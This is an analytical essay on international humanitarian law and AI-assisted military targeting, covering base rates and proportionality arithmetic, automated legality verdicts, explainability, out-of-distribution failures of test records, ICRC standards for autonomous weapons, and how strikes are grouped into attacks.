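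Finding a person is a separate task from identifying them as a fighter, and it has its own errors. Suppose one program is right nine times in ten about who is a fighter, and a phone-tracking tool is right nine times in ten about where that person is. If the errors are unrelated, about one strike in five will go wrong, but an officer who has seen only one of the figures will expect one in ten.

The estimate of civilian harm may come from yet another piece of software. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists five kinds of error behind unintended civilian harm in the US counterterrorism campaign: misidentified targets, undetected civilians, secondary explosions, civilians who entered the target area after the weapon's release, and errors in the proportionality assessment made before the strike. A commander who knew everything about how a system picks its targets could still face the last four. The important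 facts for the estimate are when somebody last counted the residents and whom the count left out, such as people in a basement or a displaced family staying with relatives.

### One system in two districts

Suppose a system flags 90% of the fighters in a population and 5% of the civilians. The probability that a flagged person is a fighter also depends on the base rate, the share of the population who are fighters.

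An army uses the system in a front-line district, where 20% of the residents are fighters, and in a rear district, where 2% are. Out of every 1,000 people in the front-line district, the system flags 180 of the 200 fighters and 40 of the 800 civilians, so 82% of the people it flags are fighters. In the rear district, it flags 18 of the 20 fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so only 27% of the people it flags are fighters. The software and its error rates are the same in both places, but the rear district has far more civilians for each fighter, so a larger share of the people flagged there are civilians.

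The term "false positive rate" can hide this difference. Wolf defines it as the rate at which the system wrongly classifies non-targets as targets, which seems to be the 5% that holds in both districts. But in some of Wolf's examples it is the share of flagged people who are civilians, which would be 18% in the front-line district and 73% in the rear. An officer who receives a "false positive rate" of 5% therefore needs to ask whether it is a share of non-targets or of flagged people. The share of flagged people who are civilians also affects which precautions are feasible. Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage, and halving the errors saves far more people when two in ten nominations are wrong than when one in a hundred is.

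Now suppose the army strikes flagged people in their homes, and its staff expect each strike to kill the flagged person and four bystanders. Suppose also that the death of one fighter counts as one unit of military advantage. If every flag were correct, each strike would kill four civilians for one fighter. Because some flags are wrong, the expected ratio of civilians to fighters killed is higher, and it is higher still if the count of bystanders is out of date. If six displaced relatives have moved into each home since the count, each strike would kill ten bystanders.

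| | Front-line district | Rear district |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who are fighters | 20% | 2% |
| Flagged people who are fighters | 82% | 27% |
| Expected advantage per strike | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Expected civilian deaths per strike, with four bystanders | 4.18 | 4.73 |
| Civilian deaths per fighter killed, with four bystanders | 5.1 | 17.6 |
| Expected civilian deaths per strike, with ten bystanders | 10.18 | 10.73 |
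| Civilian deaths per fighter killed, with ten bystanders | 12.4 | 39.9 |

The expected number of civilian deaths is the number of bystanders plus the probability that the flagged person is a civilian. In the front-line district, for example, that is 4 plus 0.18, or 4.18. Dividing this total by the expected advantage gives the expected number of civilian deaths for each fighter killed.

The base rate and the outdated count affect different sides of the comparison. Moving from the front-line district to the rear adds only about half a death per strike, but it cuts the expected advantage by two thirds because most strikes there would kill no fighter. The outdated count does not change the advantage but more than doubles the deaths. A commander would have to ask about both the classifier and the bystanders to learn that most strikes in the rear district achieve nothing and that the outdated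 count is the larger source of civilian deaths.

IHL does not make a ratio of 5.1 lawful or one of 17.6 unlawful. The ratios also count a rocket engineer and a cook as one unit each, though a commander would be right to value them very differently.

In the rear district, the attack fails before proportionality arises. A flagged person there is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, so the flag alone cannot verify the target, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The flag does raise the chance that somebody is a fighter from 2% to 27%, which is a good reason to look more closely. It is harder to say whether an 82% chance is enough in the front-line district. If a few more hours of surveillance could feasibly settle the matter, the duty to verify seems to require them, whatever the percentage.

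The army could also change the figures by setting a stricter threshold. If the new threshold flagged 60% of fighters and only 0.5% of civilians, the system would flag 12 fighters and about 5 civilians per 1,000 people in the rear district, so 71% of those flagged would be fighters. But it would miss 8 of the 20 fighters instead of 2. Alternatively, the army could keep the old threshold and improve the human check. If operators rejected four out of five wrongly flagged civilians without rejecting any fighters, the share of fighters on the list would rise from 27% to about 65%. Either change would help a great deal, but the list would still not be safe to act on without other evidence.

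Lawyers disagree about whether the death of a misidentified target belongs in the proportionality assessment. The Lieber Institute's *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of “Incidental” Civilian Harm* defines incidental harm as an undesired consequence of an attack directed against a military objective. On a strict reading, a civilian whom the attackers mistake for a fighter is the object of the attack, so the death falls under the rules on distinction and verification. Others argue that the proportionality rule covers civilian deaths that attackers can expect, and an army that knows 18% of its system's flags are wrong can expect some. Dorsey similarly holds that knowledge of a system's error tendencies should also inform the proportionality assessment.

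The example suggests that this dispute makes a fairly small difference. Leaving the flagged person's own death out of the count lowers the ratio from 5.1 to 4.9 in the front-line district and from 17.6 to 14.9 in the rear. Misidentification weakens the case for an attack mainly by reducing the military advantage, and neither side in the dispute has any reason to count killing somebody who was not a fighter as an advantage.

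### Systems that output a verdict

Some researchers have tried to automate the weighing itself. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, a position paper for a 2022 workshop, outlined a hypothetical system that would apply the legal tests of the targeting cycle. It would list the possible attacks, predict the results of each one with their probabilities, and score those results against values such as military advantage and the lives of civilians. For proportionality, it would divide the expected harm by the expected advantage. If the result is no higher than a threshold called *p*, the attack is legal, and otherwise it is illegal:

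harm ÷ advantage ≤ *p*

The paper leaves the value of *p* open, yet *p* can decide whether an attack is legal. In the front-line district, with four bystanders, the ratio was 5.1. The framework would use scores instead of deaths, but the logic is the same. Lowering *p* from 6 to 5 would change the attack from legal to illegal, even though the target and the residents stayed the same.

The scores depend on people's values too. Human annotators would give each possible result of an attack a score for every value, and a model would learn to predict those scores. Somebody who does not know the annotators' scale cannot interpret *p*, since doubling every harm score has the same effect as halving *p*. The annotators may also have taken sides in an unresolved argument. Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that attackers must give harm to a child more weight than harm to an adult. For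 a house with three children in it, annotators who accept this would produce a different result from annotators who do not. The officer reading the verdict could not tell which view the annotators held.

Kwik and colleagues want the legal tests to run as explicit rules that people can inspect, but would allow more opaque methods, such as deep neural networks, for predicting results and scoring them. A lawyer could then easily check the division, but the contestable judgements are in the two numbers that go into it and in *p*. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that human commanders do not think of harm and advantage as quantities, and they present the design as an exploration of what is possible in principle.

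In *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2025), Maathuis and Scharringa trained a model that combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with fuzzy logic, which works with overlapping categories such as "low" and "high". In ordinary words, one of its rules is that an attack is highly disproportionate if the expected injuries are low, the deaths are high, civilian objects suffer damage and the military advantage is very low. Few people would dispute that rule, but cases near the boundaries between categories are harder. Six expected deaths might count as partly "medium" and partly "high". The model learns from its training cases how much of each to assign, so the curves that set these proportions amount to a judgement about how bad six deaths are.

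The researchers compared four versions of the model, two of which gave a yes-or-no answer. Of those two, the version that ignored psychological harm was correct in 72% of cases, and the version that included it was correct in 64%. The other two versions sorted attacks into four grades, and the one that included psychological harm was more accurate, at 68% against 61%. A user who chose the more accurate yes-or-no version would therefore have chosen one that gives psychological harm no weight. The four grades could also cause confusion, because one of them is "low disproportional". IHL does not allow a commander to launch an attack that is only slightly excessive, so a user would have to know that an attack with this grade is still prohibited.

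"Correct" in these results means that the model agreed with the case's label. Maathuis and Scharringa do not report who assigned the labels or what standard they applied, which may be the most important thing to know about this kind of model. A panel of military lawyers might have labelled the cases differently from a panel of engineers, and a model could score 72% against either set of labels. The accuracy figure also does not separate wrongly forbidding an attack, which loses a military opportunity, from wrongly permitting one, which can kill civilians.

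A user of such a verdict therefore needs to know everything that a user of ordinary estimates needs to know, plus the built-in value weights: which harms count, how much each one counts, and where the limit is. Without this knowledge, the user could not compare the weights with their own judgement and disagree, and would be adopting the moral views of unknown annotators.

### Do numbers push out judgement?

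Woodcock thinks a tool that recommends whether an attack is proportionate is unfit for its purpose, even as an aid. One reason is that a machine-learning model rates a new attack by how well it fits patterns in the training cases, but the law requires people to judge each attack on its own circumstances. Another is that any formula needs an invented common measure for harm and advantage. Woodcock also argues that commanders work out what is reasonable through shared training and experience, and that a program has no sense of what a human life is worth because it is not alive and cannot die.

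These reasons vary in strength. The point about context is good against Maathuis and Scharringa's model, which receives a few graded inputs, because somebody has to judge the details of an attack and turn them into grades before the model runs. It is weaker against the general-purpose models of 2026, which can process a whole case file and respond to questions about its details. The lack of a common measure is a more lasting problem. However capable the model is, somebody has to choose *p* or an equivalent, and data about past strikes will not show what the choice should be.

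Dorsey's objection is wider because it also covers tools that only estimate harm. Dorsey traces military faith in numbers to the Vietnam War, when the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to turn reports on villages into measures of progress in pacification. Subjective inputs and manipulated data undermined the system. The underlying mistake, which critics named after US defence secretary Robert McNamara, is to treat whatever is hard to measure as unimportant. Dorsey sees the same mistake in software that estimates deaths but leaves out secondary explosions and longer-term effects on civilians.

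An early estimate can act as an anchor, as a casualty cut-off value can. If the staff estimate four deaths and the commander then receives a report of newly arrived families, he or she may raise the estimate only to five or six when the evidence supports ten. Experiments on automation bias offer evidence on how far people defer to a machine's figures.

One reason to want better estimates is that commanders who refuse to use numbers still have to estimate, and they do it in their heads, where nobody can check it. Many people who heard that a system flags 90% of fighters and only 5% of civilians would assume that most people on its list were fighters, and in the rear district they would be badly wrong. A few lines of arithmetic would correct them, but experience and good faith might not. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites his earlier work on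 using AI to improve compliance with IHL, and the US military seems to see that potential too. After the Minab strike, US Central Command expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A program that compared every target record with recent public maps and flagged discrepancies could plausibly catch an error like the one at Minab.

Evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm is harder to find. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the United States introduced AI into its targeting. This does not show that the software caused the increase, since the number and type of strikes can change for many other reasons, and results from those early tools are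 weak evidence about current ones. But it is a reason to check whether better data processing protects civilians rather than assume that it will.

Dorsey's own proposals rely partly on numbers. They include comparing the harm planners expected with the harm found in later assessments, using the same measures for both, so that armed forces can correct their estimates, which requires writing the estimates down. Dorsey and the defenders of better estimates could therefore agree on quite a lot, such as recording how many residents the staff expected, when they last counted them and how often the system's flags have been right.

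The disagreement is sharper over what the commander should see. A display that reads "proportionate" or "4" encourages the commander to defer to it, as Dorsey and Woodcock fear. One that reads "27% likely to be a fighter, four to ten bystanders, residents last counted two months ago, basement not included" is also mostly numbers, but it gives the commander several reasons to stop and look again.

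## Must users know how a system selects targets, or only how often it errs?

A commander who reads that a flagged person is 27% likely to be a fighter knows roughly how often the system is wrong, but not why. Some writers think a measured error rate is enough if it comes from good tests. But the ICRC says that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must be able to understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. Others think users need to know how a system works only where that affects a decision they have to make.

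### Relying on a test record

Soldiers routinely rely on equipment they could not explain, as gunners do with firing tables. It seems odd to expect an officer to be able to explain equipment just because it contains a neural network.

Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013) provides part of the legal groundwork for this view. It responded to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Schmitt separates the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of its use. A rifle is a lawful weapon that a soldier can use unlawfully, by shooting a civilian, while biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. He argues that some conceivable autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but that others would be unlawful only if misused. He adds that every weapon since the catapult has been liable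 to malfunction, and compares an autonomous weapon that strays outside its parameters to a missile that loses guidance.

Schmitt's point that the risk of malfunction does not make a missile unlawful raises the question of how often it malfunctions, which a test record can answer. But applying his point to what users must know goes further than he does, since he is discussing the weapons themselves. He also cites a 2012 US directive that requires operators and commanders to understand a system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" in realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. An error rate alone would not meet that requirement.

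The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that a user who knows when a weapon will and won't work, and acts on that knowledge, can use it lawfully without knowing why. Military training already teaches soldiers this about ordinary weapons without teaching them to design or repair them. Wood also thinks opacity is often harmless. The AI pilots that have beaten humans in simulated dogfights are almost certainly opaque, but they are unlikely to mistake a civilian for an enemy in close combat between fighter jets.

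Wood also answers critics who call autonomous systems unpredictable. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know exactly what it will do because they don't know what is down there. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnels. He thinks users need to be able to predict how a system will respond to what it encounters.

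That is already much more than an error rate. A system with a 2% error rate might fail at random or whenever it rains, and users can't predict when it will work unless they know which. Wood's own example of a disaster supports this. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an advanced combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Wood blames poor teamwork and a poor interface between crew and machine, and denies that opacity was the cause. He is probably right that explaining the software's internal processes better would not have saved the airliner. But he also quotes a description of the crew as overconfident in the system's abilities, which suggests that they did not know its limits well enough.

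### When the record stops applying

The hardest case for this view is a system with an excellent record that fails without warning in conditions nobody tested. Suppose an army buys software that recognises mobile rocket launchers from the air. In tests it finds 98% of launchers and wrongly flags only 10 of 1,000 civilian lorries. But almost every launcher in the training and test images stood under camouflage netting, and none of the lorries did. The software has learned to respond mainly to netting.

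The army then uses the software in a fruit-growing district, where one lorry in five carries its load under shade netting. It flags nearly all of these and 1% of the others, so the share of civilian lorries it wrongly flags rises from 1% to about 21%, while its confidence scores stay high.

William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether acceptable test results can justify using a system that may be reaching right answers for the wrong reasons and may later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences.

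More tests of the same kind would not help. If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, the testers can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%, and after 3,000 trials without an error, that it is below 0.1%. But these limits hold only if the trials resemble the later uses. Thousands more pictures of launchers under nets would make the army more confident in an error rate that does not apply among the orchards.

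UNIDIR (2021), announcing a later report by Holland Michel, warned that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in real use as they did in tests, and that some of their failures are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". A test is still not evidence about conditions it left out, even though recognition software has improved greatly since then. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, predicts that AI weapons will share the latent failure modes of self-driving cars and their poor handling of uncertainty, and favours rigorous testing over bans. A system's record can also go out of date even if the system stays in the same place, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists this kind of drift among the hazards of military AI.

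A missile that loses guidance is a poor comparison here, because such failures tend to be scattered in time and place, so an average describes them fairly well. The launcher software makes the same mistake every time, and it always endangers people who put nets over fruit. Every copy has the same fault, so a hundred munitions running the software could repeat the mistake in one afternoon.

An enemy can also deliberately make a test record worthless. Once its engineers work out that netting triggers the software, they can take the nets off their launchers and drape them over empty trailers. A past error rate is a good guide only while the conditions that produced it stay the same, and the enemy has a strong incentive to change them.

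Wood could reply that the testers should have included lorries with nets. He assumes that developers act in good faith, look for problems as hard as they can, and set their systems to risk missing targets rather than raise false alarms. He also leaves aside systems that keep learning in the field. But no test programme can include everything, so the testers need a reason to try shade netting rather than something else. The best reason would be evidence that netting affects how the software selects targets.

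### "Understand, predict and explain"

Under the ICRC's October 2025 position paper, the army could not rely on the record alone. If an autonomous weapon's design prevents its user from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, the ICRC considers using it "tantamount to blind firing", because the user could not direct it at a military objective or limit its effects. A weapon this opaque in all its normal uses is indiscriminate by nature, and IHL prohibits it outright. If the user can foresee the weapon's effects in some settings but not in the one at hand, using it there is an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC wants a treaty to state both prohibitions explicitly.

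The paper also lists what the user must understand. The questions below apply that list to an autonomous munition running the launcher software.

| What the user must understand | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Nature and functioning of the sensors | Does the camera still work at dusk or in fog? |
| Definition of the target profile | Which features of a vehicle trigger a strike? |
| Potential effects in the circumstances | Who is likely to be standing near a vehicle when the munition hits it? |
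| Risk of error or malfunction | What else has triggered it, and in what conditions? |
| Tampering | Could an enemy alter the software or the images it receives? |
| Deception and countermeasures | What happens if the enemy puts netting on a bus? |

None of these questions is about computer code. The ICRC's comparison with ordinary guided bombs suggests that users need a similar level of detail. Some bombs steer towards a spot of laser light on the target, while others steer by GPS satellite signals. The ICRC says that users must know which kind they have, because smoke can block a laser and an enemy can broadcast false GPS signals.

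Suppose laser-guided and GPS-guided bombs have each hit their targets in 95 of 100 tests, and a commander wants to bomb a depot beside an apartment block. The laser-guided bomb may miss the depot and hit the apartments if the enemy has covered the area in smoke, and the GPS-guided bomb may do the same if the enemy is broadcasting false signals. The test scores alone give the commander no basis for choosing between the bombs. A commander who also knows what each bomb depends on can choose easily, without knowing how a receiver calculates its position.

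So far, the ICRC asks for much the same thing as Wood, who wants users to know when a weapon will fail. They differ more over the word "explain". Suppose a neural network identifies one class of enemy submarine by its sound. Testers have tried it on every type of merchant ship in the region and it has never mistaken one for the submarine, but nobody can say why it classifies any particular sound as it does. Its user can predict what it will do but cannot explain why. Wood would allow this weapon, but a strict reading of the ICRC's standard would forbid it.

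The strict reading seems too strict for the moment of attack. Everything on the ICRC's list helps the user predict what the weapon will strike, which suggests that explanation matters at that moment mainly because it helps with prediction. Explanation has separate value before and after an attack. The ICRC also requires a weapon to be explainable to the people who carry out its legal review, partly so that they can assess whether it will meet the law's requirements after an attack. *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, by the campaign group Article 36, similarly argues that a legal requirement of "explicability" would rule out some kinds of system, help reviewers scrutinise others, and make it easier to hold people to account.

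Under the ICRC's standard, the army should not have activated the munition in the orchard district, because it did not know about the lorries. According to the paper, activating an autonomous weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the user does not know what, if anything, other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it.

Taken literally, though, that test would prohibit almost any machine-learning weapon near civilians, because nobody can list everything that might trigger a neural network. If UNIDIR is right that some failures are impossible to anticipate, even a very careful army could not pass it. The ICRC proposes milder treaty wording, under which users would have to understand the effects "sufficiently" to be reasonably satisfied that the attack will not be indiscriminate. The ICRC would also help users by limiting where and for how long these weapons operate, since a user who knows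 that only warships are within reach has much less to rule out.

The paper is less convincing on swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate and may behave in ways that no single one would. It questions whether a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a complex swarm whose behaviour can only be predicted as a probability distribution. But the landing point of an artillery shell is also predicted as a probability distribution, and commanders use that distribution to estimate harm. The objection to swarms must instead be that nobody has measured how the swarm behaves in conditions like those of the attack, or that its behaviour varies too much with its surroundings for such measurements to be reliable.

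The ICRC wrote its standard for autonomous weapons, and its paper excludes decision-support systems. When the launcher software flags a target, an officer can look at the video before approving a strike. If the video shows crates of apricots under the net, the officer can reject the flag without knowing why the software raised it. "Blind firing" would fairly describe this process only if the officer approved flags without looking at anything else.

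### Knowledge that affects a decision

Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, take a position between these two. They find no explicit ban on opaque AI in IHL and accept that the law does not demand perfect accuracy. But the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions all depend on what an attacker can foresee, so opacity is a legal problem to the extent that it stops people from foreseeing a system's effects. They conclude that states arguably could not use a fully opaque system lawfully.

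They say a commander needs a "reasonable understanding" of how the system will work in the situation at hand, but does not need to study algorithms. Few commanders have the training for a full technical analysis, and nobody can carry one out when lives are at stake. They suggest that this understanding could come from knowing how changes in the inputs affect the outputs. For the launcher software, it would be enough to know that putting a net over a vehicle makes the software much more likely to flag it.

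Someone has to discover a fault before commanders can be warned about it, so Kwik and Van Engers place most of the need for interpretability in design and testing. They borrow a comparison with exams, in which students have to show their working so that the examiner can tell whether they have learned the method or misunderstood it. If testers could see that the software was getting the right answers by relying on netting, they could correct the fault. They could also approve the software with conditions, such as a ban on using it where farmers use shade nets, which would give the commander a simple rule to follow.

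A failure to pass on such knowledge contributed to the Patriot air-defence system mistakenly shooting down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kwik and Van Engers cite findings that the people responsible had paid too little attention to discovering the system's weaknesses during design. Its operators therefore did not know about weaknesses they could have guarded against.

Requiring interpretable software can lead to more civilian deaths, because opaque models are sometimes more accurate. Suppose the army could replace the launcher software with a simpler program that wrongly flags 3% of civilian lorries everywhere. The opaque software wrongly flags 1% in most places and 21% in fruit-growing districts, so it would make fewer mistakes overall only if less than a tenth of the lorries it encountered were in those districts. An army that knew about the netting could do better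 than with either program alone by using the opaque software only outside those districts.

Kwik and Van Engers acknowledge this kind of trade-off and rule out only a design that gives up all interpretability for performance. Holland Michel similarly asks what level of understandability is appropriate "in any given instance of use", which implies that the level can vary. Further knowledge would change few decisions for the crew of a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open water, but many for an officer who sends munitions over a farming district.

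This approach sorts known facts well, but it has trouble with unknown ones. The officer in the orchard district had no reason to ask about netting and could not tell that the answer would matter until somebody found it. The officer could still have asked which kinds of place the testers had tried and what the software does with objects unlike those in the tests. If nobody knows how the software handles such objects, that is a reason to check each flag by other means or choose another weapon.

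A warning light only partly solves the problem. Boothby wants testers to establish whether a system will reliably notify the operator when hacking, bias, corrupted software or something else stops it from operating as designed. He also points out that a system can perform as designed and still do its task incorrectly, as the launcher software does. Nothing in that software is broken, so a fault alarm would not go off. An alarm for unfamiliar images might also miss the error, because netting is the most familiar thing in the training data.

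If nobody has discovered the fault, even a diligent officer cannot know about it, and the officer's judgment depends heavily on what he or she assumes. Relying on the test record means assuming that the error rate is still 1%. Taking the ICRC's test literally means not using the weapon at all. Given the arguments above, I think it would be better to assume that the error rate is unknown outside the tested conditions.

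 An officer can then still use the software to decide where to look, but cannot put its 1% into a proportionality estimate.

### Can explanations of single outputs help?

Developers can add an explanation to a machine-learning output after the system has produced it. For images, they often use a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that contributed most to the result. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the output, but an unfaithful or uninformative one can look just as convincing.

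Wood takes a 2019 example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which a picture of a dog appears with two heatmaps. One marks the system's evidence for a Siberian husky, and the other marks its evidence for a transverse flute. The two heatmaps look almost the same. Somebody who saw only the first would probably find it reassuring, although they would learn very little from it about why the system preferred "husky" to "flute".

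Even a faithful heatmap could mislead the officer in the orchard district. It would highlight the netting over the lorry's load, which did produce the flag. But a real launcher would also be covered with netting, so the officer might well take the heatmap as confirmation. With one image and four minutes, the officer couldn't test whether the system was relying on the netting alone. A tester could go through a thousand heatmaps, notice that they always highlighted netting and never wheels or launch tubes, and then edit the nets out of the images to see whether the scores fell sharply.

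This supports Wood's claim that explanations mainly help designers and troubleshooters. He adds that short explanations leave out subtle factors, while long ones take too long to read in combat. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody reads them. He also worries that armed forces will treat explainability as a formality and let people with only general training operate systems they don't know well.

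Rudin's example predates language models that can generate fluent explanations of their outputs. If an officer asks such a model why it recommended a house as a target, the answer is another output and may not describe the process that produced the recommendation. Kwik and Van Engers say that explanations should be accurate as well as persuasive, and an officer could easily mistake a well-written explanation for an accurate one.

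The model's answer can still be useful if it points to evidence that the officer can inspect. "Two lorries unloaded rocket crates here on 3 June" directs the officer to that day's footage, whose value as evidence doesn't depend on how the model works internally. But the answer may mention the crates and omit the school bus that parks outside every weekday, so staff would need to search separately for evidence against the recommendation.

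### Trusting people who are also opaque

Commanders trust informants and subordinates without being able to inspect their brains, and people do not always explain their own judgements accurately. If this trust is reasonable, opacity alone cannot make it unreasonable to trust a machine.

Wood prefers a comparison with combat dogs. A handler who has trained with a dog for a long time can usually predict its behaviour, often better than an animal psychologist with a deeper theory of what drives dogs. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, but doubts that a stranger could use his descriptions of them. He wants armed forces to pair AI systems with dedicated handlers in the same way.

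This is a good argument for long practice with one system, but familiarity has limits. A user who has only worked with the launcher software in places without shade nets will be as surprised as anyone by how it behaves in the orchards. Unlike a dog, a system can also change its behaviour overnight because of a software update, while the screen looks the same.

Boothby sees a different advantage in relying on people. Both people and machines make errors, but he argues that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's errors, while it may be impossible to find out in time what went wrong in an AI process. Machine errors are sometimes easier to investigate, because testers can run the same image through a program a thousand times with small changes, which they can't do with an informant. But people's failings are more familiar. A commander who knows that a sergeant sees badly in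 the dark and may exaggerate when frightened can allow for it without test data.

The facts Colonel Klein lacked about his informant near Kunduz correspond to facts about a targeting system's sensors and test record. A careful officer would also want to know why an informant might be wrong about a particular person. An informant who has been right about fighters 19 times in 20 deserves much less trust when he names a neighbour who is suing him over a field.

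## How well must the place and time of use be known?

When an informant names a particular man, an officer can ask whether the informant has a grudge against him. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon has no particular person or vehicle to ask about, because the weapon's surroundings will determine what it strikes, as the ICRC noted again in March 2026.

The place and time of use therefore matter more than they do for other weapons. A pilot who bombs a depot at three in the morning needs to know about one street at about one time. A munition that searches a district for six hours could strike any street at any time in that period, so its user has to know something about all of those streets and hours. The user needs this knowledge even if they understand the system well. An officer who knew that the launcher software responds to netting would still have to find out whether anyone in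 the district puts nets over lorries.

### Every strike the weapon might make

The requirement in the ICRC's position paper that "any and all possible strikes" be lawful follows from the timing of the legal assessment. People must make that assessment, and nobody has to act again once the weapon is active, so they must make it by the time of activation. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation. Users do not know then which strike will follow, so they must assess every one that could occur in the area while the weapon is active.

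Lawyers disagree about whether an attack begins when users activate the weapon or only when the weapon detects or selects something. The ICRC supports the earlier moment by pointing to the law on mines, under which several of the rules on attacks apply from the time soldiers lay a mine. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) adds that, from activation, anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not found them yet. The study was a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), so it is not independent support, but the argument is good.

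The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes before the strike. How hard this is depends partly on the target. An enemy tank will normally remain a military objective all day, but a civilian van that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers to the front is one only while the army uses it that way. Someone who activates a weapon against such vans in the morning would have to know what every similar van in the area will be doing for the rest of the day. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Even with that restriction, the risk to civilians can change before the strike, for example if a tank stops beside a school.

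Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that users cannot finish the proportionality assessment at activation, because attackers must verify a target before they can judge proportionality. The duty to verify concerns the specific person or object that the attacker will strike. Users may know that rocket launchers are military objectives, but nobody can verify whether a particular object is a launcher or a lorry before the weapon finds it. In Sari's account, people and the machine each perform part of the verification.

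This describes what happens more accurately than the ICRC does, but if nobody is supervising the weapon, nobody is there to complete the proportionality assessment, and matching an object to a target profile does not weigh harm against advantage. The two positions also require similar knowledge in practice. On the ICRC's view, the user makes up for not knowing the particular object by knowing what else in the area could trigger a strike. On Sari's view, the user leaves the final match to the machine, so needs to know how reliably it tells targets from the civilian objects in that area.

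The ICRC's word "possible" needs qualification. An artillery shell could land on a distant school, but the proportionality rule concerns harm that attackers can expect. Elsewhere in its paper, the ICRC asks users to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which suggests that they may disregard remote possibilities. They must still consider a foreseeable strike, even if other strikes are more likely.

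Suppose a munition will hit one of ten enemy radars, each equally likely. Nine are in empty fields, but the tenth is beside a clinic, and a strike on it would kill ten people. The average is one death, which might seem acceptable for a radar. If ten deaths would be excessive, however, the ICRC's standard forbids activating the munition, because one of the foreseeable strikes would be unlawful. The user therefore has to know whether there is a clinic, whereas a user who relied on the average would need to know only roughly how many radars are near civilians. Even someone who prefers the average would have to find out about the clinic if feasible, because the duty to take precautions would then require them to leave it out of the search area.

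### One attack or several?

When a weapon strikes more than once, the user also has to know which strikes to weigh together as one attack. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) summarises an article by Jonathan Kwik on this problem, using an example. At noon, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock, the commander uses it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots. Counting shots gives thirteen attacks, counting tanks gives eight, and counting activations gives two. Kwik's method groups strikes that are close in time and space, and gives five. The summary does not explain this figure, but Kwik probably counts the platoon as one attack and the four tanks on separate roads as four more.

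The narrowest count could make autonomous weapons unusable, since a commander would have to assess every shot. The broadest count allows a great deal of violence on one assessment and also changes the proportionality judgement. Suppose that three of the tanks on the roads stand at empty junctions and the fourth is beside a bread queue, where a strike would kill six people. The commander weighs six deaths against four tanks if the activation is a single attack, but against only one tank if each strike is a separate attack.

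The ICRC's position falls between these. The commander must assess each strike separately but may value its target in light of a larger, clearly limited attack, as with the radars in the ICRC's air-defence example. If the attackers need all four roads, the fourth tank is worth more than a tank parked alone in a forest, and the commander may weigh the six deaths at the bread queue against that higher value. But the three strikes that harmed no civilians do not offset those deaths.

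To claim the higher value, the commander must know how the strikes depend on one another. Suppose the operation succeeds only if the weapon destroys all four tanks, and it has an 80% chance of destroying each. If those chances are independent, it will destroy all four only about 41% of the time, so the commander should discount the advantage of opening the city. Suppose instead that the attackers need only one road. Destroying the first tank opens it, and the later strikes gain much less, but the weapon will keep attacking unless somebody has limited it to one strike.

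Kwik's test of closeness and the ICRC's test of military purpose can lead to different conclusions. Two radars thirty kilometres apart may belong to one air-defence network, while two vehicles on the same street may be unrelated. Purpose seems the better guide to which advantages a commander may count together, because distance alone does not show whether destroying one target increases the value of destroying another. But purpose is also easier to abuse, since almost any two strikes serve the purpose of winning the war. The ICRC guards against this by insisting on a finite attack with defined limits.

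### A ship, open country and a city

How much a user must know varies greatly with the setting. If the crew of a warship under missile attack switch its defensive gun to automatic fire for ten minutes, they need to know what else is flying or sailing within range, whether any of it could match the speed and heading of an incoming missile, and where stray rounds will fall. The ship's radar supplies much of this information. Boulanin and colleagues note that crews of air-defence systems also use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships to keep away. The military advantage is easy to judge, because a missile that gets through may sink the ship. But civilians may be nearby, as they were when the Vincennes shot down an airliner over the Gulf, so the crew must also know about air routes and shipping lanes in the area.

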